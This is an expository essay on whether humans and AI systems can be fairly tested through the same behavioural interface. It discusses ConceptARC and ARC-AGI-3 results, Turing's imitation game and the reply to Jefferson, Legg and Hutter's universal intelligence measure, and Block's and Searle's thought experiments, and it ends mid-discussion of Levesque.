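# Testing human and artificial intelligence through the same behavioural interface

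## What it means to test people and machines through one interface

In both human intelligence testing and AI evaluation, a tester sets tasks, records the answers and scores them. AI developers often report how their systems do on tasks that people have also tried, and readers tend to treat the two scores as comparable. Some philosophers and researchers defend this comparison, arguing that the same tasks, permitted actions and scoring method can be used to test any system, whether it runs on neurons or computer chips. Critics reply that such a test misses something, for instance how the system arrived at its answers. The dispute is about intelligence, which here means learning, reasoning and solving unfamiliar problems. Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it feels anything, is a separate question that can't be settled by scores on a reasoning test.

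### One puzzle in two formats

ConceptARC is a collection of 480 small grid puzzles, thirty for each of sixteen simple concepts such as "above and below". The solver studies a few worked examples, each showing a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the input is a strip of coloured squares, and the right answer is a single square in the colour at the middle of the strip.

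People get the puzzle as a picture and fill in the answer with an on-screen editor. Programs usually get an array of numbers, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and return an array. The picture and the array carry the same information, but *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) points out that a person sees symmetries and rotations in a coloured grid at once and would find it tedious to work them out from numbers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues tested three AI models of that year on the whole collection and compared the results with answers that online participants had given in an earlier study. An answer counted only if it matched the official solution exactly.

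The *interface* is what the test-taker sees, what it may do, and what the tester records and scores. The person sees the picture and answers in the editor, while the program receives the array and gives a typed reply. Both are marked by exact match. The *implementation* is whatever produces the answer, such as a brain, a neural network or a table of stored answers. The *construct* is the ability the tester wants to measure, as distinct from the score. ConceptARC is meant to measure a grasp of simple concepts that carries over from one setting to another, but the score is only a count of matching grids.

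*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. It is a property of the conclusion, so the same score can support a modest conclusion well ("this model produces the right grid for most of these puzzles") and an ambitious one poorly ("this model reasons about abstractions as people do").

The idea of an interface comes from software engineering, where it means a specification of what a component must do that leaves open how the component does it. For example, the interface of a sorting routine might require it to return any list of numbers in ascending order. One programmer may write a routine that keeps swapping neighbours until the list is in order, and another may write one that splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Either version can replace the other without changes to the programs that use it. The idea behind testing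 people and machines through one interface is that a tester can likewise examine what a mind does without needing to know how it does it. The analogy is imperfect because a software interface covers every permitted input, and an engineer can often read the code to check that it complies, whereas a test of intelligence samples a few hundred inputs and the tester has to infer the rest.

### Turing's typed conversation

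The mathematician Alan Turing designed an early test interface specifically to hide the implementation. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) first describes a game for three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and questions both to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong identification, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. The answers are typed so that the interrogator cannot use their voices to identify them, ideally over a teleprinter, a device that prints messages sent by wire. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

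He hid the players because he wanted a "fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Skin, voice and looks fall on the physical side. He saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty contests any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Typed questions can still reach almost any field of human endeavour, and his own specimens cover poetry, arithmetic and chess. (That behaviour is enough to go on at all is a further claim, for which Turing argued separately.)

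An interface that hides the body can still favour one kind of test-taker. The teleprinter in Turing's game hides a face but transmits delays and mistakes. One of his specimen questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the reply comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Turing remarked that a man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once through slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He also took seriously the objection that the odds are weighted against the machine, because it has to imitate a person when it might be doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do.

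### What a tester can see

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, a critique of behavioural testing in AI, uses a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew in 1982 between three levels of description. The computational level is what a system computes, the algorithmic level is the procedure by which it does so, and the implementational level is the physical mechanism that carries the procedure out. For the strip puzzle, the computational description is a mapping from each strip to the colour in its middle. An algorithmic description might be "count the squares, then go halfway along". At the implementational level there are nerve cells or chips. (Marr's lowest level is purely physical, whereas the implementation behind a test interface takes in the procedure as well.)

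Konigsberg places Turing's test entirely at the computational level, since it checks only whether the right outputs follow from the inputs. A grid puzzle marked by exact match is also a test at this level, except that the tester sees only a sample of the mapping from inputs to outputs.

Answers alone can hide how a solver reached them. Beger and colleagues asked the models to write down their rules, and also had rules from people. One person's rule for the strip puzzle was to select the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, working from the array of digits, wrote a rule that finds the numbers that occur least often, puts them in ascending order and takes the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. That rule fits all the worked examples and produced the right answer, but it treats the digits as quantities when they are arbitrary labels for colours. On a strip coded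 2, 5, 8, both rules return 5. On a strip coded 5, 2, 8, the person's rule returns 2 and Claude's still returns 5. A tester who uses only strips like the first cannot tell the two rules apart from the answers alone.

Psychologists know this difficulty from work with animals. Voudouris, writing for a Cambridge research programme that studies AI systems as "another kingdom of species", retells a story that the naturalist George Romanes published in 1892 about a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing down the latch. The cat may have understood the mechanism, copied people she had watched, or learned by trial and error. Testing her on a slightly different door would help to decide between these explanations. Someone testing an AI can likewise choose inputs for which the candidate procedures would give different outputs, or widen the interface by recording the intermediate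 steps or asking for an explanation. These methods provide indirect evidence about the algorithmic level. The physical level remains hidden, apart from clues such as a thirty-second pause over a sum.

### The claim, and what "fairly" means in it

The common-interface claim is that one set of interfaces can fairly assess any system, including a person, whatever its implementation. Neither what the system is made of nor the procedure it uses to produce answers affects the marking, except so far as it shows in behaviour.

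ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for people and AI systems, comes close to putting the claim into practice. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test-taker is given a 64-by-64 grid in sixteen colours and at most seven kinds of action, but no instructions, not even the goal. The score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. Reasoning that leaves the game unchanged doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. The foundation, a non-profit that runs the test, says that counting actions allows a "standardized comparison between biological and artificial agents".

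On a strict reading of the claim, every test-taker gets the same display and controls. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, use a looser reading. They keep the task the same but fit the display and controls to each test-taker, provided that this neither adds information about the task nor hides any. One of their exercises exists both as a string of characters and as graphics for people, who would typically score much better with the graphics. They also cite Stephen Hawking, who could not speak and whose slow output would have hampered him badly on a conventional intelligence test. Another of their examples is Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. Others thought she was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. No one would consider it unfair to let her answer a test that way. If the claim is to cover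 every system, then, "one set of interfaces" probably has to mean a set of equivalent ones, and the claim depends on what makes two interfaces equivalent.

That is a question about fairness, and specialists in educational testing have worked on it for decades. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, start from the American professional standards for testing, which treat fairness as equitable treatment, access to the construct, lack of measurement bias and validity of interpretation. The last two both concern whether scores mean the same for everyone, so we can combine them and distinguish three senses of fairness. A test gives *equal treatment* if every test-taker gets the same tasks, rules and scoring. It gives *equal access* if nothing irrelevant to the ability being tested stops a test-taker from showing it.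 It has *equal meaning* if the same score supports the same conclusion about every test-taker.

A school examination can give every pupil the same paper and still be unfair in other ways. *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing*, from the American educational assessment centre NCIEA, gives the example of a mathematics test so full of language that it in fact tests reading. A weak reader who is good at mathematics has no chance to show it, and a low mark may reflect poor mathematics for one child and poor reading for another.

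Showing people and OpenAI's model o3 the same pictures of the grid puzzles likewise did not give them equal access. In experiments by Beger and colleagues, people solved 73% of the puzzles from pictures at the first attempt, and o3 solved 5.6%. (The response formats also differed, since o3 had to type its answer as numbers and people used the editor.) When o3 received the same puzzles as arrays, it solved 77.1%. Part of the difficulty with the pictures was in reading them, since models often misjudged the size of the grid.

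The same result also doesn't necessarily mean the same thing for people and machines. When o3 could run small programs as it worked, its accuracy on pictures rose to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. A wrong answer from o3 was therefore weak evidence that it had missed the concept. How often people understand the concept but still answer wrongly is unknown, because nobody collected their rules for wrong answers.

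Giving o3 arrays largely removes the access problem, but its correct answers can then overstate its grasp of the intended concept. With arrays, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or not based on the intended concept, like Claude's rule about the second smallest number. The share among people's correct answers was about 7%. The human figure is uncertain because roughly 19% of the rules behind those answers were missing or too unclear to classify, but the gap is wide enough that a correct answer is better evidence that a person has grasped the concept than that o3 has.

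An interface can meet Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's condition, that it must neither add nor hide information, and still affect scores. They note that translating between formats can require extra computation. Beger and colleagues swapped the ten digits for ten symbols such as "?" and "&", which preserves the information exactly. On the original ARC puzzles, on which ConceptARC is based, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. Layout matters too, and *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) estimates that a poorly chosen text format lowers performance by around 10%.

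Machines may not always do better with numbers, or people with pictures. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of an ARC-AGI-3 game as raw numbers, and the model took 200 to 300 actions without finishing. With an image of the same level, it needed 12 to 24. This was a single trial by an independent researcher and is weak evidence on its own, but it points the opposite way from the o3 result. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) supplies every frame as both text and an image in its own ARC-AGI-3 experiments, and cautiously treats text alone as a different version of the test environment.

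A defender of the common-interface claim might hope that better design will solve the problem of fairness between formats. Three further objections are more fundamental, and they apply to human examinations as well as to AI.

1. Hidden internal differences: two systems can give identical answers through processes so different that only one of them is intelligent, and the answers alone cannot reveal which.
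2. Gaming: a score can rise without any rise in the ability, for example when a developer trains a model on vast numbers of puzzles that closely resemble those in the test.
3. No clear criterion of success: existing tests mostly lack a principled definition of intelligence behind them, so that, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo complain, the ability ends up being whatever the test measures.

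## The case for judging every system by its behaviour alone

Defenders of the common-interface claim argue that a tester doesn't have to look inside a machine before calling it intelligent, even if different processes can produce identical answers, because nobody does this with people. A teacher decides that a pupil is bright by talking to her and marking her work, without ever seeing a scan of her brain.

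### The parity argument

We can set this reply out as an argument with three premises.

1. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without inspecting their brains, and we are right to.
2. Anyone who demands more of a machine needs a reason for thinking that the same behaviour is weaker evidence when a machine produces it.
3. Nobody has given a good reason.

It follows that a machine that behaves as intelligently as a person should get the same credit. The argument doesn't settle how much behaviour is enough. A sceptic who thinks a good conversation shows very little can accept the argument, as long as he applies the same standard to people.

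*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* article by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, relies on this argument to claim that large language models are already generally intelligent. When we judge other people, Chen and colleagues write, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". They say we go by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and that although no single test is decisive, the evidence accumulates. The philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes the article's main passages in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

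They sort that evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in the University of California's account of the article. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

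The first premise has to be that we are *right* to judge people by their behaviour, because a universal habit can still be a bad one. The main support for this premise is that judging people this way works. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School about whether people can trust AI, point out that we explain and predict one another well enough to run complex societies, although none of us can inspect anyone else's neural circuitry. We do it by asking for reasons, changing an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and checking whether what people say today is consistent with what they said yesterday. These checks matter because people often invent their reasons after the fact without knowing it. Chater and Myers add that we trust people partly because their minds are built like ours, a point that critics of the parity argument emphasise.

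In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro supports the second premise with a case from the history of human testing. Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston, wrote accomplished poetry, and in 1772 printers refused to believe that it was hers. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her about the classics and her own poems, then signed a statement that she was the author. White poets did not have to go through this. Even afterwards, critics dismissed her poems as imitation without real creative intelligence. Gilestro says that the moral situations of Wheatley and a language model are not comparable, and that he compares only the form of the argument.

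The doubters made two different demands of Wheatley. The doubt about authorship was insulting, but she could remove it by answering questions. No poem or answer could have removed the charge of imitation, because the critics had already decided to count whatever she wrote as imitation. The second premise lets testers set machines hard examinations, but it rules out holding machines, and never people, to a demand that no performance could meet.

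### Turing's reply to Jefferson

In 1950 Turing responded to a demand for evidence beyond behaviour. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a lecture the year before that he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. By this standard even a superb sonnet would not be enough, because the machine might have written it without thinking or feeling anything.

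Turing answered that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, and the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. Turing allowed that it may be the most logical view, but it makes conversation difficult, since A will believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the opposite. People avoid this dispute by adopting what he called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist, and thought he would probably accept the imitation game as a test once he saw the alternative.

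Turing then described how a tester might tell understanding from recitation without looking inside. He pointed out that universities already do this with the viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined a viva for a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner mentions Mr Pickwick and points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

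Jefferson had called the artificial signalling of feeling "an easy contrivance". Turing took him to mean something like a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet. A recording would fail this viva at the second question, because each question depends on the answer before it. If a machine kept giving answers this good, Turing doubted Jefferson would still call it an easy contrivance.

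Turing's reply to Jefferson is strong against anyone who says that behaviour is worthless as evidence, but weaker against someone who says that behaviour is good evidence in people because we know other things about them, such as that they have brains like our own. Someone who holds this view can extend the polite convention to people but not to machines without becoming a solipsist. Turing did not answer this position there, so the third premise still needs a defence. He also left open Jefferson's question about feeling. He granted that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether a machine could do well in the game.

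### Dennett on how hard the test is

A conversation gives strong evidence of intelligence only if it is demanding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test on this ground in *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985. Dennett (2004) writes that people "mis-imagine the test by orders of magnitude" because they picture small talk and forget that the interrogator may ask about anything.

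To get through the four questions in the sonnet viva, the machine needs to know about metre, what people find flattering, Dickens, the calendar, and the difference between a typical day and a special one. It also can't prepare, since the examiner might have asked about cricket or tax. Dennett concluded that nothing could pass an unrestricted test like this unless it could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things. A short conversation can therefore probe a very broad ability. Driving examiners reason the same way when they license someone for decades after watching them drive for less than an hour.

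Weak programs have done badly under simple questioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that at the end of the twentieth century, programs in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, came nowhere near Turing's standard, and judges could unmask them with questions that were not very subtle. Turing's standard was fairly low. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Dennett did not think Turing had wanted such contests. In his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), he describes the test as a "conversation-stopper" that other people put to an unintended use.

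Dennett thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass the Turing test, but Chen and colleagues think current models already perform at that level. A reader who accepts both Dennett's view of the difficulty and their view of the models has a good argument that the models are intelligent. Someone who is sure the models are not intelligent can instead conclude that the test was easier than Dennett believed. To choose between these conclusions, we would need to know how searching the conversations were, and five minutes with an average interrogator is much less demanding than the test Dennett defended.

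### Reasons for asking more of machines

The third premise is that no one has a good reason to treat the same behaviour as weaker evidence in a machine. We can't prove this conclusively, because someone may come up with a new reason. Chen and colleagues therefore examine the familiar ones one by one.

Some critics say that intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues answer that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Others object that language models do not set their own goals. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still count as intelligent. A third objection is that models need vastly more data than children do. Chen and colleagues respond by comparing two chess masters who play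 equally well, although one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one.

Some of these replies are better than others. The article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the alien on the radio might be intelligent and still fail this definition, since it lacks human abilities such as motor control. The chess comparison works if intelligence means skill someone already has, but most people would say the master who needed only a year has more talent. If intelligence includes the ability to learn, as it does in many definitions, slow learning counts against the models.

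A tester can measure how quickly a system learns, whether it can pursue a goal through a long task, and whether it can do things that need a body, all without looking inside it. Critics who raise these points are asking for more or different behavioural evidence, which the parity argument allows as long as people have to meet the same standard.

To refute the third premise, a critic has to argue that the same behaviour is weaker evidence when it comes from a machine. Two of the replies to Chen and colleagues do this. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, argues that knowing that an answer came from an unaided human brain is itself relevant evidence. Vannacci's (2026) letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain what they do without appealing to understanding. If either is right,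 the parity argument fails at this premise.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

A conversational test needs a human judge and favours those with particular cultural knowledge, such as familiarity with Dickens. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs, robots and chatbots without a judge. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

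An agent here is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't explain the goal in words to every system, which is also why animal trainers use food.

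In one simple environment, the agent has two buttons, "up" and "down", and gets a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. It has to discover this rule from the rewards. Each possible reward is half the size of the one before. An agent that alternates collects every reward, one that presses at random collects about half the total on average, and one that sticks to a single button gets nothing.

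The measure adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward after any such history.
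- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen reference computer (a different computer may give a different K).
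- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the universal intelligence of the agent.

The full sum has infinitely many terms, but a version with only two environments shows how it works. The simple environment has K = 2, which gives it a weight of 1/4, and the complex one has K = 4, which gives it a weight of 1/16. Agent A does well in the simple environment and badly in the complex one, while Agent B is mediocre in the simple environment and perfect in the complex one.

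| Environment | Weight | A's expected reward | A's weighted reward | B's expected reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| K = 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 1.0 | 0.0625 |
| Total | | | 0.2125 | | 0.1875 |

A comes out ahead, although B's average reward is higher (0.75 against 0.5), because the simple environment counts four times as much.

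Unequal weights are unavoidable, since equal weights over an infinite list of environments cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests for people already rely on this principle. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial can also fit all four numbers and give 58 as the fifth, but no examiner would accept that answer. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that expect simple patterns will do better on average.

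*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the definition as a conscientious attempt but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor. In the example, B would win with equal weights, so the choice of weights changes the result. Someone who rejects the razor could still judge agents by behaviour alone, but would need another way to combine the results.

The measure sensibly gives narrow skill a low score. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn almost all the available reward in a chess environment but very little in others, so its total would be tiny. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, because that program can learn at least some simple patterns in almost any environment.

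The formula includes nothing about how an agent is implemented. The agent appears only as π, a rule that links histories to actions, and Legg and Hutter say that π could even be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". If a brain and a computer program would respond with the same probabilities after every possible history, they are the same π and get the same score. The scale gives people no special status. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether people might score lower than some learning algorithms, but said this was difficult to know without experiments.

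### From a definition to a test

No one can calculate the score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments, the rewards may continue for ever, and no program can work out K in every case. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and said they were offering a definition, with a practical test to follow.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed such a test to be universal, meaning suitable for people, animals and machines, and "anytime", meaning that a tester can stop it at any moment and still get a score. A longer test gives a more accurate score. Insa Cabrera (2010), in *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes*, a student project that built part of the software, explains that a website trying to keep out crude bots needs a rough answer in seconds, while someone about to give a program serious responsibilities can wait for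 a reliable one.

The first change was to give the agent a limited number of turns in a limited sample of environments. K also had to be replaced with a measure that a computer can calculate. Legg and Hutter had suggested one by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. Hernández-Orallo had already used Levin's measure to grade letter series by difficulty in an earlier test, the C-test, which people had taken with plausible results. An easy item was to continue the series a, d, g, j (the answer is m).

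A random sample of environments would include many useless ones. In some, the agent gets the same reward whatever it does, so an intelligent agent scores the same as one that acts at random. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore limited the test to environments in which the agent's choices affect its rewards.

They also balanced the environments so that random behaviour earns zero on average. In a guessing game that pays 1 for the right button and 0 for a wrong one, blind guessing averages 0.5 with two buttons and 0.1 with ten. An agent that averages 0.5 has therefore learned nothing in the two-button game but a good deal in the ten-button game. If a wrong answer instead carries a penalty of 1 with two buttons and one ninth with ten, blind guessing averages zero in both games. An agent that is right half the time still gets zero with two buttons, but about 0.44 with ten. A score above zero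 now indicates that the agent has done better than chance in either game.

The last change was to adapt the test to whoever is taking it. It begins with very simple environments, and later ones become harder or easier depending on how well the agent does. Eye tests and many computerised school tests work similarly, because questions that are far too easy or far too hard reveal little. The speed of interaction also adapts, since a program may be able to take thousands of turns in a second and a person can't. Legg and Hutter's formula is based on turns rather than time, but a practical test has to finish, and a fixed pace would suit one kind of test-taker better than another.

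Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later extended the same idea by proposing customised displays and controls. Researchers built a prototype, and *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports the first trial on people and programs.

### Evidence of intelligence, or intelligence itself

People who say that we should judge systems by their behaviour may mean that behaviour is the best evidence of intelligence. Or they may be making the stronger claim that intelligence is nothing more than suitable behaviour over a wide enough range of situations.

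In practice the two versions usually lead to the same verdict. Suppose a student does brilliantly in a viva, and the examiners then find an earpiece through which an expert was supplying the answers. A supporter of the modest version would fail the student because his answers turned out not to be evidence that he understood the subject. A supporter of the strong version would also fail him, because he would answer badly without the earpiece and so behaves poorly across situations. They disagree only about a system that would behave well in every situation but turned out to work in a way that seems unintelligent. This discovery could change the verdict under the modest version but not under the strong one.

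Legg and Hutter hold the strong version of this view and call their approach "unabashedly functional". They do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an impossibly large table of stored answers. Understanding matters to them only so far as it affects performance, and their measure already accounts for any such effect. They do not deny that consciousness or emotion exists, but they aim to build powerful and flexible machines, and for that purpose what matters is how well something works.

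Chen and colleagues argue for the modest version, at least in their passages on method, where they describe inferring intelligence from accumulating evidence. Gilestro says outright that behaviour is evidence and not proof, but he comes close to the strong version because he defines intelligence as a capacity for flexible and appropriate behaviour and thinks it extravagant to suppose that a system with every outward mark of understanding might lack the real thing. Dennett's defence of the Turing test needs only the modest version, since he argues that the test would be very hard to pass without intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe clearly separate the score from the ability. They later said that their own prototype might well be universal and yet not measure intelligence properly.

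It is harder to tell which version Turing held. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in another comment on Daily Nous, finds it natural to read him as saying that intelligence consists in behaviour that suits a range of circumstances, which is the strong version. But Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and offered the game as a replacement. He also accepted that a machine might think and still do badly in the game, which would be odd if he believed that thinking was just doing well in it. His reply to Jefferson works on either version.

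The parity argument supports only the modest version, because it starts from how we find out that other people are intelligent, which can differ from what intelligence is. A doctor may diagnose an infection from the symptoms alone without believing that an infection is just a set of symptoms. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* uses this contrast to explain why people disagree about Turing's test. Some think of intelligence as an illness, with a germ behind the symptoms, while those who approve of the test think of it as fluency in Italian. If Pietro has spoken perfect Italian for an hour, it makes no sense to say that he is faking, because there "the symptoms are the fluency". The comparison makes the strong version attractive, but someone who thinks that intelligence is something behind the behaviour will deny that it is like fluency.

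In *What is Intelligence?*, Mitropolsky (2026) offers an argument specifically for the strong version. Suppose system B converses with a partner that it knows is equally likely to be another copy of B or a different system, A, pretending to be B. If B can't identify its partner correctly much more than half the time, A counts as at least as intelligent as B, because as far as B can tell, A can do everything B can. Mitropolsky calls this perhaps the only possible definition of relative intelligence. He reasons that we have only observation to go on, so two things that no observation can tell apart are the same.

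One difficulty is that B may be a poor judge. If B always guessed by coin toss, it would be right half the time against any opponent, and even a trivial program would count as at least as intelligent as B. Mitropolsky admits that his reasoning assumes a basically competent agent. A more serious difficulty is that B can observe only the conversation. An engineer who opened up A and B might tell them apart at once, and that would be an observation too. To exclude it, a defender of the strong version must show that what the engineer finds is irrelevant to intelligence, which the critics deny.

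## The case that inner workings decide whether a system is intelligent

Examining a system's inner workings could change our judgement of whether it is intelligent only if something could behave intelligently in every situation without being intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that he thinks would do this. He uses it to defend psychologism, his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

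### A machine that looks up its replies

Block begins by strengthening the view he wants to refute. Turing's test relies on a human judge, who may reject an intelligent machine because it has an odd style or accept a crude one. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it returned a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

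Block therefore takes the judge out. On his improved version, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. The word "capacity" covers a paralysed person, who can't reply, and someone playing dumb, who won't. He also grants, though he doubts it, that someone could define "sensible" without already assuming what intelligence is. His argument then goes like this:

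1. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a limited number of words. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is therefore enormous but finite.
2. A very large team of programmers could in principle list every such conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
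3. The programmers store the list in a simple machine. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on.
4. The machine can now reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so the improved definition counts it as intelligent.
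5. All it does is match sentences against a list. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

A recording of a sonnet would fail Turing's oral examination at the second question, but this machine would pass because its programmers have prepared a reply to every possible follow-up. The same kind of machine could pass a longer test if it had a longer list of replies. Block extends the idea to a robot. If its senses have limited resolution, it can receive only a finite number of sequences of sights and sounds in a given time, and the programmers could store a suitable movement for each.

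Defenders of behavioural testing usually resist step 5. Legg and Hutter, for instance, are willing to call a big enough table intelligent. Block replies with the example of Jones, who seems to be a genius when he plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones is copying each grandmaster's moves on the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Once we know this, his brilliant chess is no evidence that he is intelligent, and Block thinks we reach this conclusion using our ordinary concept of intelligence, not a new one.

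The chess example doesn't settle the matter, because Jones would lose if he had to play one grandmaster alone. A behavioural test could expose him, as it could expose a student with an earpiece, but Block's machine needs no outside help once the conversation starts. Block says in a footnote that the real fault is the machine's elementary processing, not copying. In his view, a machine that came to hold the same list by cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, would be just as unintelligent. Step 5 therefore rests on the judgement that matching sentences against a list is too simple a process to count as thinking. Most people probably share that judgement, but someone who defines intelligence as performance has no reason to.

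Another possible objection is that a test of unpredictable length would expose the machine, because it stops responding when the hour is up. Block answers that humans can't continue indefinitely either. No human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years, and we don't conclude from this that humans lack intelligence.

### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle published a similar thought experiment in 1980. He imagines himself in a room with a large book of instructions. People outside pass him messages in Chinese, which he can't read. The instructions tell him which characters to write in response, and he passes these back. To the people outside, the replies look like those of a native speaker. Searle concludes that producing the right behaviour does not show that he understands Chinese.

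Searle's conclusion goes further than Block's. A computer also follows instructions for manipulating symbols, so if Searle is right, no computer could understand Chinese merely by running a program, however sophisticated. Block objects to one very simple kind of processing, and he thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. One can accept Block's argument and still think that a better program would understand.

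The usual answer to Searle, the Systems Reply, is that he is only one part of a system that also includes the book, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Gilestro adds that no single neuron understands English either, so if a system could understand only what its parts understand, people would understand nothing. Searle anticipated the Systems Reply and suggested that he could memorise the book and throw it away. He would then be the whole system, and he says he still would not understand Chinese.

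### Adding twenty numbers

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque argues that Searle's answer depends on what is in the book. Some books would teach Chinese to anyone who memorised them, and the question is whether a book could produce fluent replies without teaching the language. Nobody knows what a book for Chinese would look like, so Levesque uses a simpler task. A person who can't add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and has to return the total of each list.

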